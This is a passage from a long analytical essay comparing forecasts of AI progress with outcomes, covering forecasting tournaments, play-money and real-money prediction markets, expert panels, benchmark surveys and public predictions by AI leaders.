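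The experts' lead on AI nearly disappears in an average over 38 questions. Their Brier score on the olympiad question was better by 0.12, which comes to only 0.003 per question. A log score would have given their lead more weight, about 0.11 per question for the four AI questions together. The experts' larger misses on hydrogen and carbon capture counted against them. A tie on 38 questions is also weak evidence that the groups are equally skilled, because only a large difference would have shown up.

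Both groups beat a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical tournament participant, at about the 3rd percentile. Tournament participants had months to think and money at stake, so the gap reflects effort as well as ability.

Individual participants still lost to the "no change" and "the trend continues" rules, partly because so many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Suppose 50 questions each ask about an event with a true 2% chance. A forecaster who always says 2% scores 0.0004 whenever the event fails to happen, while a rule that always says 0% scores a perfect 0. If one of the 50 events happens, the rule does better on the other 49 questions, but the forecaster has a slightly better average score, 0.0196 against 0.02. If none of the events happens within a few years, the rule looks better than it is.

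This explanation only partly excuses the forecasters' loss to the simple rules. On slow-moving quantities such as carbon capture, the rules won because people expected too much change. On the AI benchmarks, a forecast of "no change" would have done very badly, since it would have left the MATH record at about 50%. Someone choosing between a forecaster and a simple rule first needs to know whether the quantity usually changes little.

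Combining forecasts improved accuracy far more than choosing one type of forecaster over another. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's, roughly the difference between the 50th and 84th percentiles. There was weak evidence that the median was more accurate than a forecast of no change, and none that it was more accurate than the trend rule. A median cancels errors in opposite directions but can't correct an error that nearly everyone shares, so the superforecasters' median stayed too low on AI however many of them contributed.

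### Short-run accuracy and long-run views

The two groups' long-range forecasts differed widely, and the organisers hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose to trust. The table gives the median forecasts, with catastrophe defined as the death of more than 10% of people within five years and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
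|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause by 2100 | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| 50% chance of advanced AI | 2060 | 2046 |

The expert figures on AI come from the AI experts, and only nine of them answered the question about advanced AI. The question concerned a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test with a questioner trying to catch it out, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play. Metaculus users' median forecasts on similar questions at the time were 2028 for an easier set of criteria and 2040 for a harder one.

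The correlations between accuracy on the 38 resolved questions and the long-run views were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A superforecaster's good record is therefore little reason to prefer 1% over 6% as the chance of extinction.

One reason the test found no link is that people who disagreed about the long run mostly agreed about the short run. The 2023 results, as quoted by one reader, found "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants who were most and least worried about AI. If both sides give similar forecasts for 2024, the events of 2024 can't show which side forecasts better. The institute's test also used accuracy across all subjects, most of them unrelated to AI. On each of the four AI questions, the group that expected faster progress and more danger was closer to the truth, though one burst of progress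 in language models is weak evidence for a forecast about 2100.

Reciprocal scores seemed to favour lower estimates of risk, because the participants who best predicted other people's answers gave lower estimates. Among the top fifth of AI experts on this measure, the median chance of extinction caused by AI was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. Superforecasters scored higher than experts mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members often discuss forecasts. Hadshar notes that this may reflect familiarity and not accuracy. Superforecasters were also further off than experts on every resolved AI question, despite their better reciprocal scores.

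Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if they were looking for support for their existing beliefs on questions whose answers would not be known for decades. Consistent with the second explanation, the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated how worried others were.

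Participants who commented on the results gave more ordinary reasons. Their teams had about a dozen mostly anonymous members, replies could take more than a week, and many written arguments were hasty. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so teams often had few experts left to persuade anyone. Over the tournament, the spread of opinion on the date of advanced AI shrank by 38% among superforecasters and grew by 35% among AI experts.

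The long-run answers were also unstable. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the probability cannot fall as the deadline is extended. About 38% of them agreed that artificial general intelligence would arrive within 50 years, but only 26% gave it at least a 50% chance by 2070. When the institute asked the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the estimates fell by about six orders of magnitude. Superforecasters are more used to small probabilities, but nobody tested whether they would show a milder version of this effect.

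More questions will be settled in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%, though only five AI experts answered.

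## Play-money and real-money markets on AI, 2022 to 2026

The 2022 tournament ended a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its participants could not revise their forecasts afterwards. Market traders can respond to news at any time, so in principle prices can keep up with fast changes in AI. But real-money betting on AI has mostly concerned events weeks or months away. Nobody seems to have published a measure of how accurate AI markets are as a group.

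### What people can bet on

On Manifold, people trade with play money and any user can open a market. Users have done so for benchmark scores, olympiad medals and famous mathematical problems, though many of these markets have had only a few dozen traders. Kalshi, a licensed US exchange, and Polymarket, which records its trades on a public blockchain, use real money and choose their own questions. Their AI questions include which company's model will top a ranking, when a company will launch a product, and what an AI company will be worth.

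AI is a tiny part of real-money betting. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) finds that sport makes up about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket. It counts dozens of AI markets, with $25 million traded in total, compared with $3.8 billion on markets about risks such as wars and bank failures.

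The article argues that these AI markets are too poor to help anyone choose a supplier or a policy. For example, Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" market covers only a few days and relies on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes rather than by how well they do a task. The author runs a company that builds AI forecasters, which compete with prediction markets, but is also a former Metaculus executive who set up Google's internal prediction market.

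### How accurate the prices are

Two large studies of real-money prices sort contracts by subject, but neither has a category for technology. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) analysed 353 million trades on 429,000 Kalshi and Polymarket contracts, and put technology launches under "Other", along with celebrity events and internet jokes. In the last hour before closing, Kalshi prices were on average close to calibrated. More than a month before closing, they were too close to 50%. Le's average correction for that period turns a price of 20 cents into a probability of about 14%, and 80 cents into about 86%.

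Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts in their last ten days. Prices were informative overall, but people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money. If AI markets behave the same way, a price of 5 cents for a dramatic AI event this month is probably too high. No study has tested that, and forecasters have underestimated AI often enough that adjusting such prices downward could be a mistake.

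High accuracy figures can also be misleading. Polymarket has reported that 90.4% of its markets were on the right side of 50% a month before they resolved. But *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) found that 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets had resolved "no", so a low price is usually right whatever traders know. Among 208 unscheduled events in armed conflicts that did happen, only 56% had prices above 50% one day before the first public report, compared with all 51 scheduled interest-rate decisions in the study.

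AI companies rarely announce launch dates far in advance, so markets on new models are probably more like the conflict markets. Fan and colleagues also found that only about an eighth of the information in conflict prices concerned when an event would happen, and the rest concerned whether it would. They recommend comparing contracts with different deadlines. A week before the US struck Iran in February 2026, a contract on a strike by the end of that month cost 20 cents, and one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Traders therefore gave a strike only a 27% chance (0.20/0.75) of coming that month if it came that year.

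The evidence on play-money markets comes from a small comparison. *Predictive Performance on Metaculus vs. Manifold Markets* compared 64 questions on mixed subjects that appeared on both sites, and found an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. The questions were not a random sample. Asterisk found too few shared questions to compare real-money markets with either site, so it is unclear whether real money improves forecasts of AI.

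### FrontierMath in 2025

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred unpublished problems, many of which would take a specialist hours or days. When it came out in November 2024, the best models solved under 2%. Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* had 34 traders. It resolved "yes" on 31 January 2025, eleven months before the deadline, after OpenAI reported 32% for its o3-mini model. Under the market's rules, a company's own blog post counted as evidence.

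Manifold also had a market titled *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, and its organisers replaced the original ranges with higher ones because AI had already exceeded expectations. It was one of the markets that Manifold briefly offered in a version with cash prizes. It had these prices in February 2025.

| Best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025 | Price |
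|---|---|
| Below 35% | 6% |
| 35–40% | 9% |
| 40–45% | 12% |
| 45–50% | 15% |
| 50–65% | 21% |
| 65–100% | 38% |

Manifold closed the cash-prize scheme and settled this market at those prices on 12 February, before its outcome was known, so a trader holding the top range got 38% of its full value. The play-money version continued. Anyone compiling Manifold's record from its list of resolved markets would need to leave out the cash version, because its settlement was not based on a FrontierMath result.

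The prices were too optimistic. Manifold's traders had given a 59% chance to scores of 50% or more, but a forecaster on Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* cited a recent best result of 49%. That question had 293 forecasters and resolved "no". Manifold's traders had probably projected January's jump too far forward, though the cash market had only 14 traders.

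### The Millennium Prize problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven problems, and six were still open in 2025. In July 2025, Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* had a price of 31% and 173 traders. A companion market, *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave an expected date of March 2034. In December 2024, AI researchers had forecast a date about twenty years later than that for long-standing open problems.

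Even a forecast of 2034 was too late. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI announced on 8 September 2026 that 10,000 AI agents had found a case in which the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down. In November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, and a computer program checked every step.

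A similar market, on the next Millennium Prize, opened at 20%, peaked at 40% in early February 2026 and fell to 15% by April, according to a machine-written summary by Octagon AI that should be treated with some caution. If those prices are right, traders were becoming more sceptical five months before the Navier–Stokes result.

These examples exaggerate how cautious traders are, because of the early-closing bias. One earlier market, on whether anyone would solve a Millennium problem before the end of 2025, did reach its deadline and resolved "no", according to Orrery's *Resolution Risk*.

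A forecast on a narrow question can be accurate and still miss the larger development. In April 2026 Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* stood at 3%, which looks accurate because Anthropic's proof came first. But a reader who took 3% to mean that a proof was far off would have been badly wrong. Two months earlier, Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?*, which had only 16 traders, implied about a 25% chance of any proof.

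### Disputes over what counts

The Navier–Stokes result would settle some markets on AI and the Millennium problems but not others, because their rules differ. Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* does not require recognition by the Clay Institute, but the market on a solution before 2030 requires a formally accepted proof, and acceptance may take much longer. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026) reports that the institute is withholding the prize until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

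Human involvement is harder to judge. The rules of Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* forbid any human help during the solution, and a comment on the market adds that a human cannot provide any part of it. Several mathematicians coordinated OpenAI's 10,000 agents but did not contribute as subject experts, according to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026). Whether that coordination counts as help with the solution is a matter of opinion.

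The price of such a market therefore combines two forecasts. If traders think AI has a 60% chance of solving a problem in time and a solution would have a 50% chance of satisfying the rules, the price should be 30%. Someone who reads that price as the chance that AI will solve the problem in time will underestimate that chance by half.

Even careful rules may need changing after trading starts. In December 2025, traders on Manifold's *Outcome of David Budden's Navier-Stokes Lean proof claim* bet on whether a claimed proof, written for the proof-checking program Lean, would hold up, and if not, why it failed. Within three days the market's creator had added rules on which version of the proof would count and which kind of failure took priority. On Polymarket, anyone can dispute a proposed outcome, and holders of a digital token called UMA then vote on it.

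Changes to a measure cause similar problems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of the tasks that a system completes half the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. In February 2026, traders in Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* priced an answer below 16 hours at 80%. But under its rules, the market might be cancelled if METR's tests changed too much to compare with the earlier ones. A trader quoted an informal poll of about a dozen METR staff, who on average gave a chance of about 40% that a similar question for the end of 2026 would turn out ambiguous. Manifold returns the stakes when a market is cancelled, so its prices are forecasts only for the case in which the measure stays comparable.

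### Money tied up for years

Markets work best when they pay out soon. Suppose a trader can earn 5% a year elsewhere. A dollar paid in five years is then worth 1/1.05⁵, or about 78 cents, today. If the trader gives an event a 90% chance, they will pay at most 90% of that, or about 71 cents, for a "yes" share that pays $1 in five years.

The distortion is worse for unlikely events. If an event has a 1% chance, a "no" share is worth only about 78 cents today, because its likely one-dollar payout is years away. "Yes" and "no" shares together cost about a dollar, so buying "no" beats a savings account only if "yes" costs more than about 22 cents. Below that price, skeptics have no financial reason to bet against the event, so a few enthusiasts can hold the market near 20% for years.

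| Time until payout | Most that "yes" is worth at a 90% chance | "Yes" price above which betting against a 1% event pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 90 cents | 1.4 cents |
| 1 year | 86 cents | 6 cents |
| 5 years | 71 cents | 22 cents |
| 10 years | 55 cents | 39 cents |

Even the 71 cents is only the most a buyer would pay. For "yes" to trade at that price, someone else must buy "no" for 29 cents, and if all traders put the probability at 90%, that "no" share is worth only 8 cents to them. The price of a long-dated contract therefore depends heavily on how much traders disagree. Bürgi and colleagues cite earlier research on the exchange InTrade, where prices well before closing were too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones, a pattern that discounting of future payouts could explain.

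Paying interest on positions reduces the problem. Kalshi began doing so in 2024, and in 2025 Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward for holding contracts in selected long-dated markets. If a position earns 4% and the same money could earn 5% elsewhere, the 22-cent threshold in the table falls to about 6 cents. Interest does not fix the other weakness of long-dated markets, that most of the useful information arrives late.

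### Thin trading

On one day in July 2025, Manifold's first market on the year of an AI solution gave 31% to 2025–2029, while a near-duplicate on the same site, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, gave that period 55%. They had 53 and 46 traders respectively. If the rules were equivalent, someone could have bought "yes" for 31 in the first market and "no" for 45 in the second, a total of 76, and collected 100 whatever happened.

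That is a certain profit of 32%, but if AI did not solve a problem early, the trader would have to wait until the end of 2029 to collect it, a return of about 6% a year. The first purchases would also have moved both prices and reduced the profit. Together, tied-up money and thin trading can let a 24-point gap between two versions of one forecast last.

Real-money markets have this problem too. In late 2026 Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had $319,365 of trading across all its ranges. In the leading range, $1.50–1.75 trillion, a "yes" share cost 68.3 cents and a "no" share 37.3 cents, so a pair that pays $1 cost about $1.06. A trader who thought the chance was between 63% and 68% had no reason to buy either. Asterisk found that higher trading volume was associated with better accuracy only in markets that lasted at least 90 days, so thin trading probably does the most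 harm to the long-dated questions that attract the fewest traders.

Markets with few traders are also easier to manipulate. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that people with a stake in AI companies may want to move prices in markets on AI timelines to influence public opinion, and that a wealthy trader could do so cheaply when there are few others.

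### Insiders

Many AI markets are about decisions that a company has already made but not announced, so its employees can bet when they are almost certain of the outcome. In early 2026 OpenAI told staff that it had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

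Other trades look suspicious, but nobody has publicly tied them to an insider. VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) describes 13 new accounts that bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023.

In the largest criminal case at an AI company, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer in May 2026 with using confidential information to make more than $1.2 million on Polymarket (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). The bets were on search trends, not AI (Fortune, 2026).

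Insiders can make prices more accurate, and Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that Polymarket and Kalshi have courted them for that reason. But other traders lose money to them and may stop trading, which would leave fewer people to trade on questions where no insider knows the answer. The gain in accuracy may also come very late. If the 13 accounts belonged to insiders, their bets revealed OpenAI's plans only a few hours before OpenAI did.

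## Forecasts made for 2025 and 2026

Market prices on AI move with the news, so they rarely show what people expected a year ahead, but two surveys do. In December 2024, a group of AI enthusiasts forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Since the summer of 2025, a paid panel of experts has answered new questions about once a month. Enough of the forecast dates have passed to compare the answers with what happened.

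### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited 421 people for its survey, mainly through X and its newsletter. Epoch AI analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. About three-quarters of respondents had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, while the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had put it at 2047. Three-quarters also saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

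| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research tasks, where 1 matches a human expert | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real faults in Python software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
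| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts were good. The median forecast was close on two of the five tests, too low on two and too high on one, while a forecast of "no change" would have been far too low on all five. The largest error was on Cybench, a hacking test. Some respondents thought laboratories would avoid publishing high scores on it because they would draw attention to the danger, but Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.5 model had solved 32 of the 39 tasks it tried.

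Some of the results are less precise than they look. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and models newer than the one tested might have scored higher. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting and final scores come from substantially different tests.

Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and about a third to two-fifths did. These ranges contained the result 87% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench, 70% on Cybench and 58% on revenue. The average over the seven measures is 77%, close to the intended 80%. Forecasters in the earlier benchmark contests had been much more overconfident, though the respondents who gave a range here were probably more careful than those who didn't.

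### Why the benchmark forecasts came close

The short lead time of one year can't be the whole explanation, because Steinhardt's contest also asked for scores less than a year ahead, and its median forecast for the MATH benchmark was 38 points too low. The respondents in December 2024 had better recent data. They had seen the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and knew that laboratories were competing on these particular tests. The organisers listed the record on each benchmark and updated the figures when OpenAI announced its o3 model later that month.

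That announcement also explains the near-perfect FrontierMath median, which was partly luck. OpenAI reported about 24% for o3, up from a previous record of 2%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the announcement and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards, so the two errors cancelled out. Forecasters elsewhere overreacted more. On Metaculus, 15 people had a median of 65.7% for the same question in February 2025, much like Manifold's traders that month, and the last Metaculus estimate was 42.4%. The 24% they started from was also inflated, since Epoch AI's own tests of o3 gave no more than about 19%.

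Self-selection probably helped too. People who follow an AI newsletter tend to expect fast progress, which is what happened in 2025. In a slow year, the same people might have forecast poorly. But within the group, those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest and did slightly worse overall, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The 2022 tournament also showed no link between short-run accuracy and long-run views.

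Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecasting researcher, came third out of the 421. Her benchmark forecasts were too high on nearly everything except FrontierMath, which suggests that not all the top forecasters had predicted the fastest progress.

### Revenue, risk levels and public concern

The group did worse on the questions about AI's effects. It underestimated revenue by almost half, even though its expectations for AI were among the highest anywhere. Part of the error came from the survey's $4.7 billion starting figure, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly 40% of the miss. The rest came from underestimating growth, which was about 4.8-fold.

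Forecasters did much better with half the lead time. By August 2025, the estimate on the Metaculus question *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024) was $29.9 billion, with only 13 participants.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its danger rating for its models in each of four areas. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. All three ratings went up, and OpenAI dropped the fourth area, persuasion, from its list. The average Brier score on the three settled questions is 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%. Three questions are too few to judge the respondents' skill, but their weapons forecast had an identifiable flaw. A model could reach the higher rating either by helping to invent new threats or by giving real help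 to people with basic training. Respondents argued that models would struggle to invent new threats and paid too little attention to the second possibility.

The forecasts were clearly too high only for public concern about AI. Some respondents expected job losses to move AI up the list of national worries within a year, but that did not happen.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest respondents volunteered, so their views are weak evidence of what established experts expected. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel to find that out. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

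Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, plus prizes for accuracy and for well-argued reasons. On most numerical questions, they give a median and the 25th and 75th percentiles of their forecast. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, about three times as long as most respondents spent on the big survey of AI researchers.

Of the people the institute invited, 14% had ties to effective altruism and 18% worked at a leading AI laboratory. Among those who took part, the shares were 28% and 8%. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for these differences, and the results barely changed. The four kinds of expert also gave similar forecasts, so the choice of experts probably matters less here than it did in 2022.

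| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 31% | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2027 | 55% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2030 | 75% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | 33% to 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Task length at 80% success, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| US work hours assisted by AI, end of 2025 | about 4% | 5.7% |
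| Revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Most of these questions have not reached their deadlines, so the early-closing bias makes the panel look more cautious than complete results might. The two forecasts for the end of 2025 avoid this problem, and they missed by less. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a FrontierMath score above 41.3%, and the actual score was just below that threshold.

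The work-hours question has the same fault as the revenue question. The organisers told panellists that AI assisted about 2% of US work hours in September 2024, and the panellists expected that share to double to 4% by the end of 2025. A later version of the source study put the share at about 4.1% for November 2024, so their forecast implied no growth from that level.

The later FrontierMath forecasts are much harder to excuse. In summer 2025 the median expert gave a 25% chance that the record score would exceed 93% by the end of 2030, and AI passed that mark more than four years before then. The public did worse, with a median forecast of a 50% score for 2030. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, forecast a score of 97% for 2030, which looks right, but only 32% for the end of 2026. Experts who gave low figures argued that good training data in advanced mathematics was scarce, that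 laboratories might lose interest, or that language models could never do work needing real creativity. Those who gave high figures mostly pointed to how fast models had mastered earlier tests.

LiveCodeBench Pro's hard section tests models on difficult programming problems. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025, and Todd puts the record at the end of that year at 53%. According to a reader who checked, the set contained only 15 problems, so models solved five and eight of them, and the 14% forecast meant about two. Scores on such a small test can vary a lot by chance, but chance can't reasonably explain a five-year error.

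The forecast of METR's time horizon is a cleaner case because the panel had very recent data. In April and May 2026, panellists estimated the longest time horizon any AI system would reach by the end of the year, at an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. The starting figure was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

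A rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is one doubling every seven months. Todd forecast 6 hours, which implies a doubling about every four months, and in October thought this was on track. The forecasts differed on whether the faster progress since 2024 would last or slow to the older pace. Todd's early forecasts often assumed a pace halfway between the two, but the faster pace has held so far. In the same survey, the median expert still expected artificial general intelligence in 2050.

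### Famous open problems in mathematics

The largest misses were about AI solving famous mathematics problems. In August and September 2025, the panel's median estimates of the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). The Navier–Stokes result came a year later, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis two months after that.

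| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers (survey) | December 2024 | Median of about 2054 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | January 2025 | Within 12 to 18 months |
| Panel experts | August–September 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
| Dan Mayland, superforecaster | 2025 | 2% by 2027, 40% by 2030, 80% by 2040 |
| Todd | 2025 | 7% by the end of 2027 |
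| Metaculus users | By June 2026 | 26.5% before 2030, median of December 2035 |

The panel's 20% for 2030 was close to what human mathematicians' past record alone would suggest. One of the seven problems was solved in the 25 years after the Clay Mathematics Institute announced the prizes. If that rate continued, the chance of another solution by the end of 2030 would be about 19%. A rate based on a single event is very uncertain, but the comparison suggests that the typical expert added almost nothing for AI's rapid progress. Several of those who gave low figures argued from this history.

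Others thought that contest and benchmark problems, which have known answers, were a poor guide to problems that need new ideas. Todd gives the same reason for the 7%. This doubt was reasonable in 2025, when the best models solved fewer than a tenth of the problems in FrontierMath's hardest set, a separate tier of problems that might each take an expert weeks. In June of that year, the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the prize problems.

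Mayland, who also helped write the panel's first paper, came closer for 2030 because he took seriously a claim from an interested party. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland says the biggest influence on his forecast was Hassabis's remark in early 2025 that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving a problem, later reported to be Navier–Stokes. Mayland had expected other panellists to give the remark more weight. Hassabis's timing was about two months too early, and a rival company solved the problem first.

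The rules will probably reward forecasters for reading the fine print rather than for predicting AI's progress in mathematics. The institute accepts a solution only when at least two years have passed since publication and mathematicians have broadly accepted it, so a "yes" by the end of 2027 required a paper published by the end of 2025. Mayland gave 2% for that reason. A forecaster who ignored the rules and gave 50%, expecting AI to solve a problem by 2027, would have been right about the mathematics but will score 0.25, worse than Mayland's 0.0004. The 2030 question may also depend on how long the institute takes to make an award, since the one earlier prize was awarded more than seven years after publication.

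Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) similarly requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The median forecast of December 2035, from only 17 people, therefore partly reflects expectations about journal publication and how the conditions will be interpreted.

### Programmers who expected to work faster

Experts have also overestimated how much AI would help. In July 2025 METR published a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects that they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI tools on each one. Beforehand, the programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. Economists predicted 39% and machine learning experts 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI.

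The programmers still believed afterwards that AI had saved them about 20% of their time, so forecasts and measures of progress that rely on people's impressions of their own productivity may be unreliable. The trial was small, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%, but even a 2% slowdown is far from a 39% saving. The trial also tested early 2025 tools on people who already knew their code thoroughly, the situation in which AI has least to add.

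METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited ones about 4% faster, though both results were compatible with no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers told METR they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, which probably removed the tasks where AI helps most. METR concluded that the figures likely understated the benefit and that the study needed a different design. The experts' forecast was therefore badly wrong for early 2025, and the follow-up doesn't establish whether or when it came true.

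### What company leaders and famous researchers said

Public claims by well-known people rarely come with probabilities, but many come with dates.

| Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, so stop training them | Hospitals still employ radiologists and compete to hire them |
| Elon Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Tesla began a small service in one city in 2025, with a monitor in each car |
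| Elon Musk, 2024: AI smarter than any one person by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| Sam Altman, January 2025: the first AI agents may join the workforce in 2025 | Disputed |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025: AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | Missed by September 2025 |

Hinton's claim combined a forecast about a technology with one about a job. AI did become good at spotting many conditions in scans, but radiologists also examine patients, advise other doctors and take responsibility for mistakes. His advice about training could have done harm, because a hospital that followed it would have run short of staff.

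Self-driving cars arrived much later than promised and still operate on a small scale. The expert panel's organisers estimated that driverless cars made 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. For 2027, the median expert forecast 7% and the median superforecaster 2%. Past delays support the superforecasters' caution, and Mayland, who forecast 2.2%, took into account that regulators must approve each new city. If growth continues at roughly a doubling each year, the superforecasters' median will prove more accurate than the experts'.

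Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also said in March 2025 that AI might be writing essentially all code within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026) judges that the 90% forecast had not come true after six months. AI wrote a much larger share of the code at a few AI companies than elsewhere, but most listeners understood the claim to cover programming in general. There is no agreed way to measure AI's share of all code, so it is hard to say how late the forecast will be.

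AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a small tracking site, marks Altman's claim as missed, along with the forecasts about radiologists, 90% of code and Musk's end-2025 date. Its one hit is the olympiad gold medal. Altman had said only that agents "may" join the workforce, and programmers did start handing work to them that year, so a more lenient grader could disagree. The score of one in five also reflects the site's choice of the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Six more forecasts on its list are unresolved.

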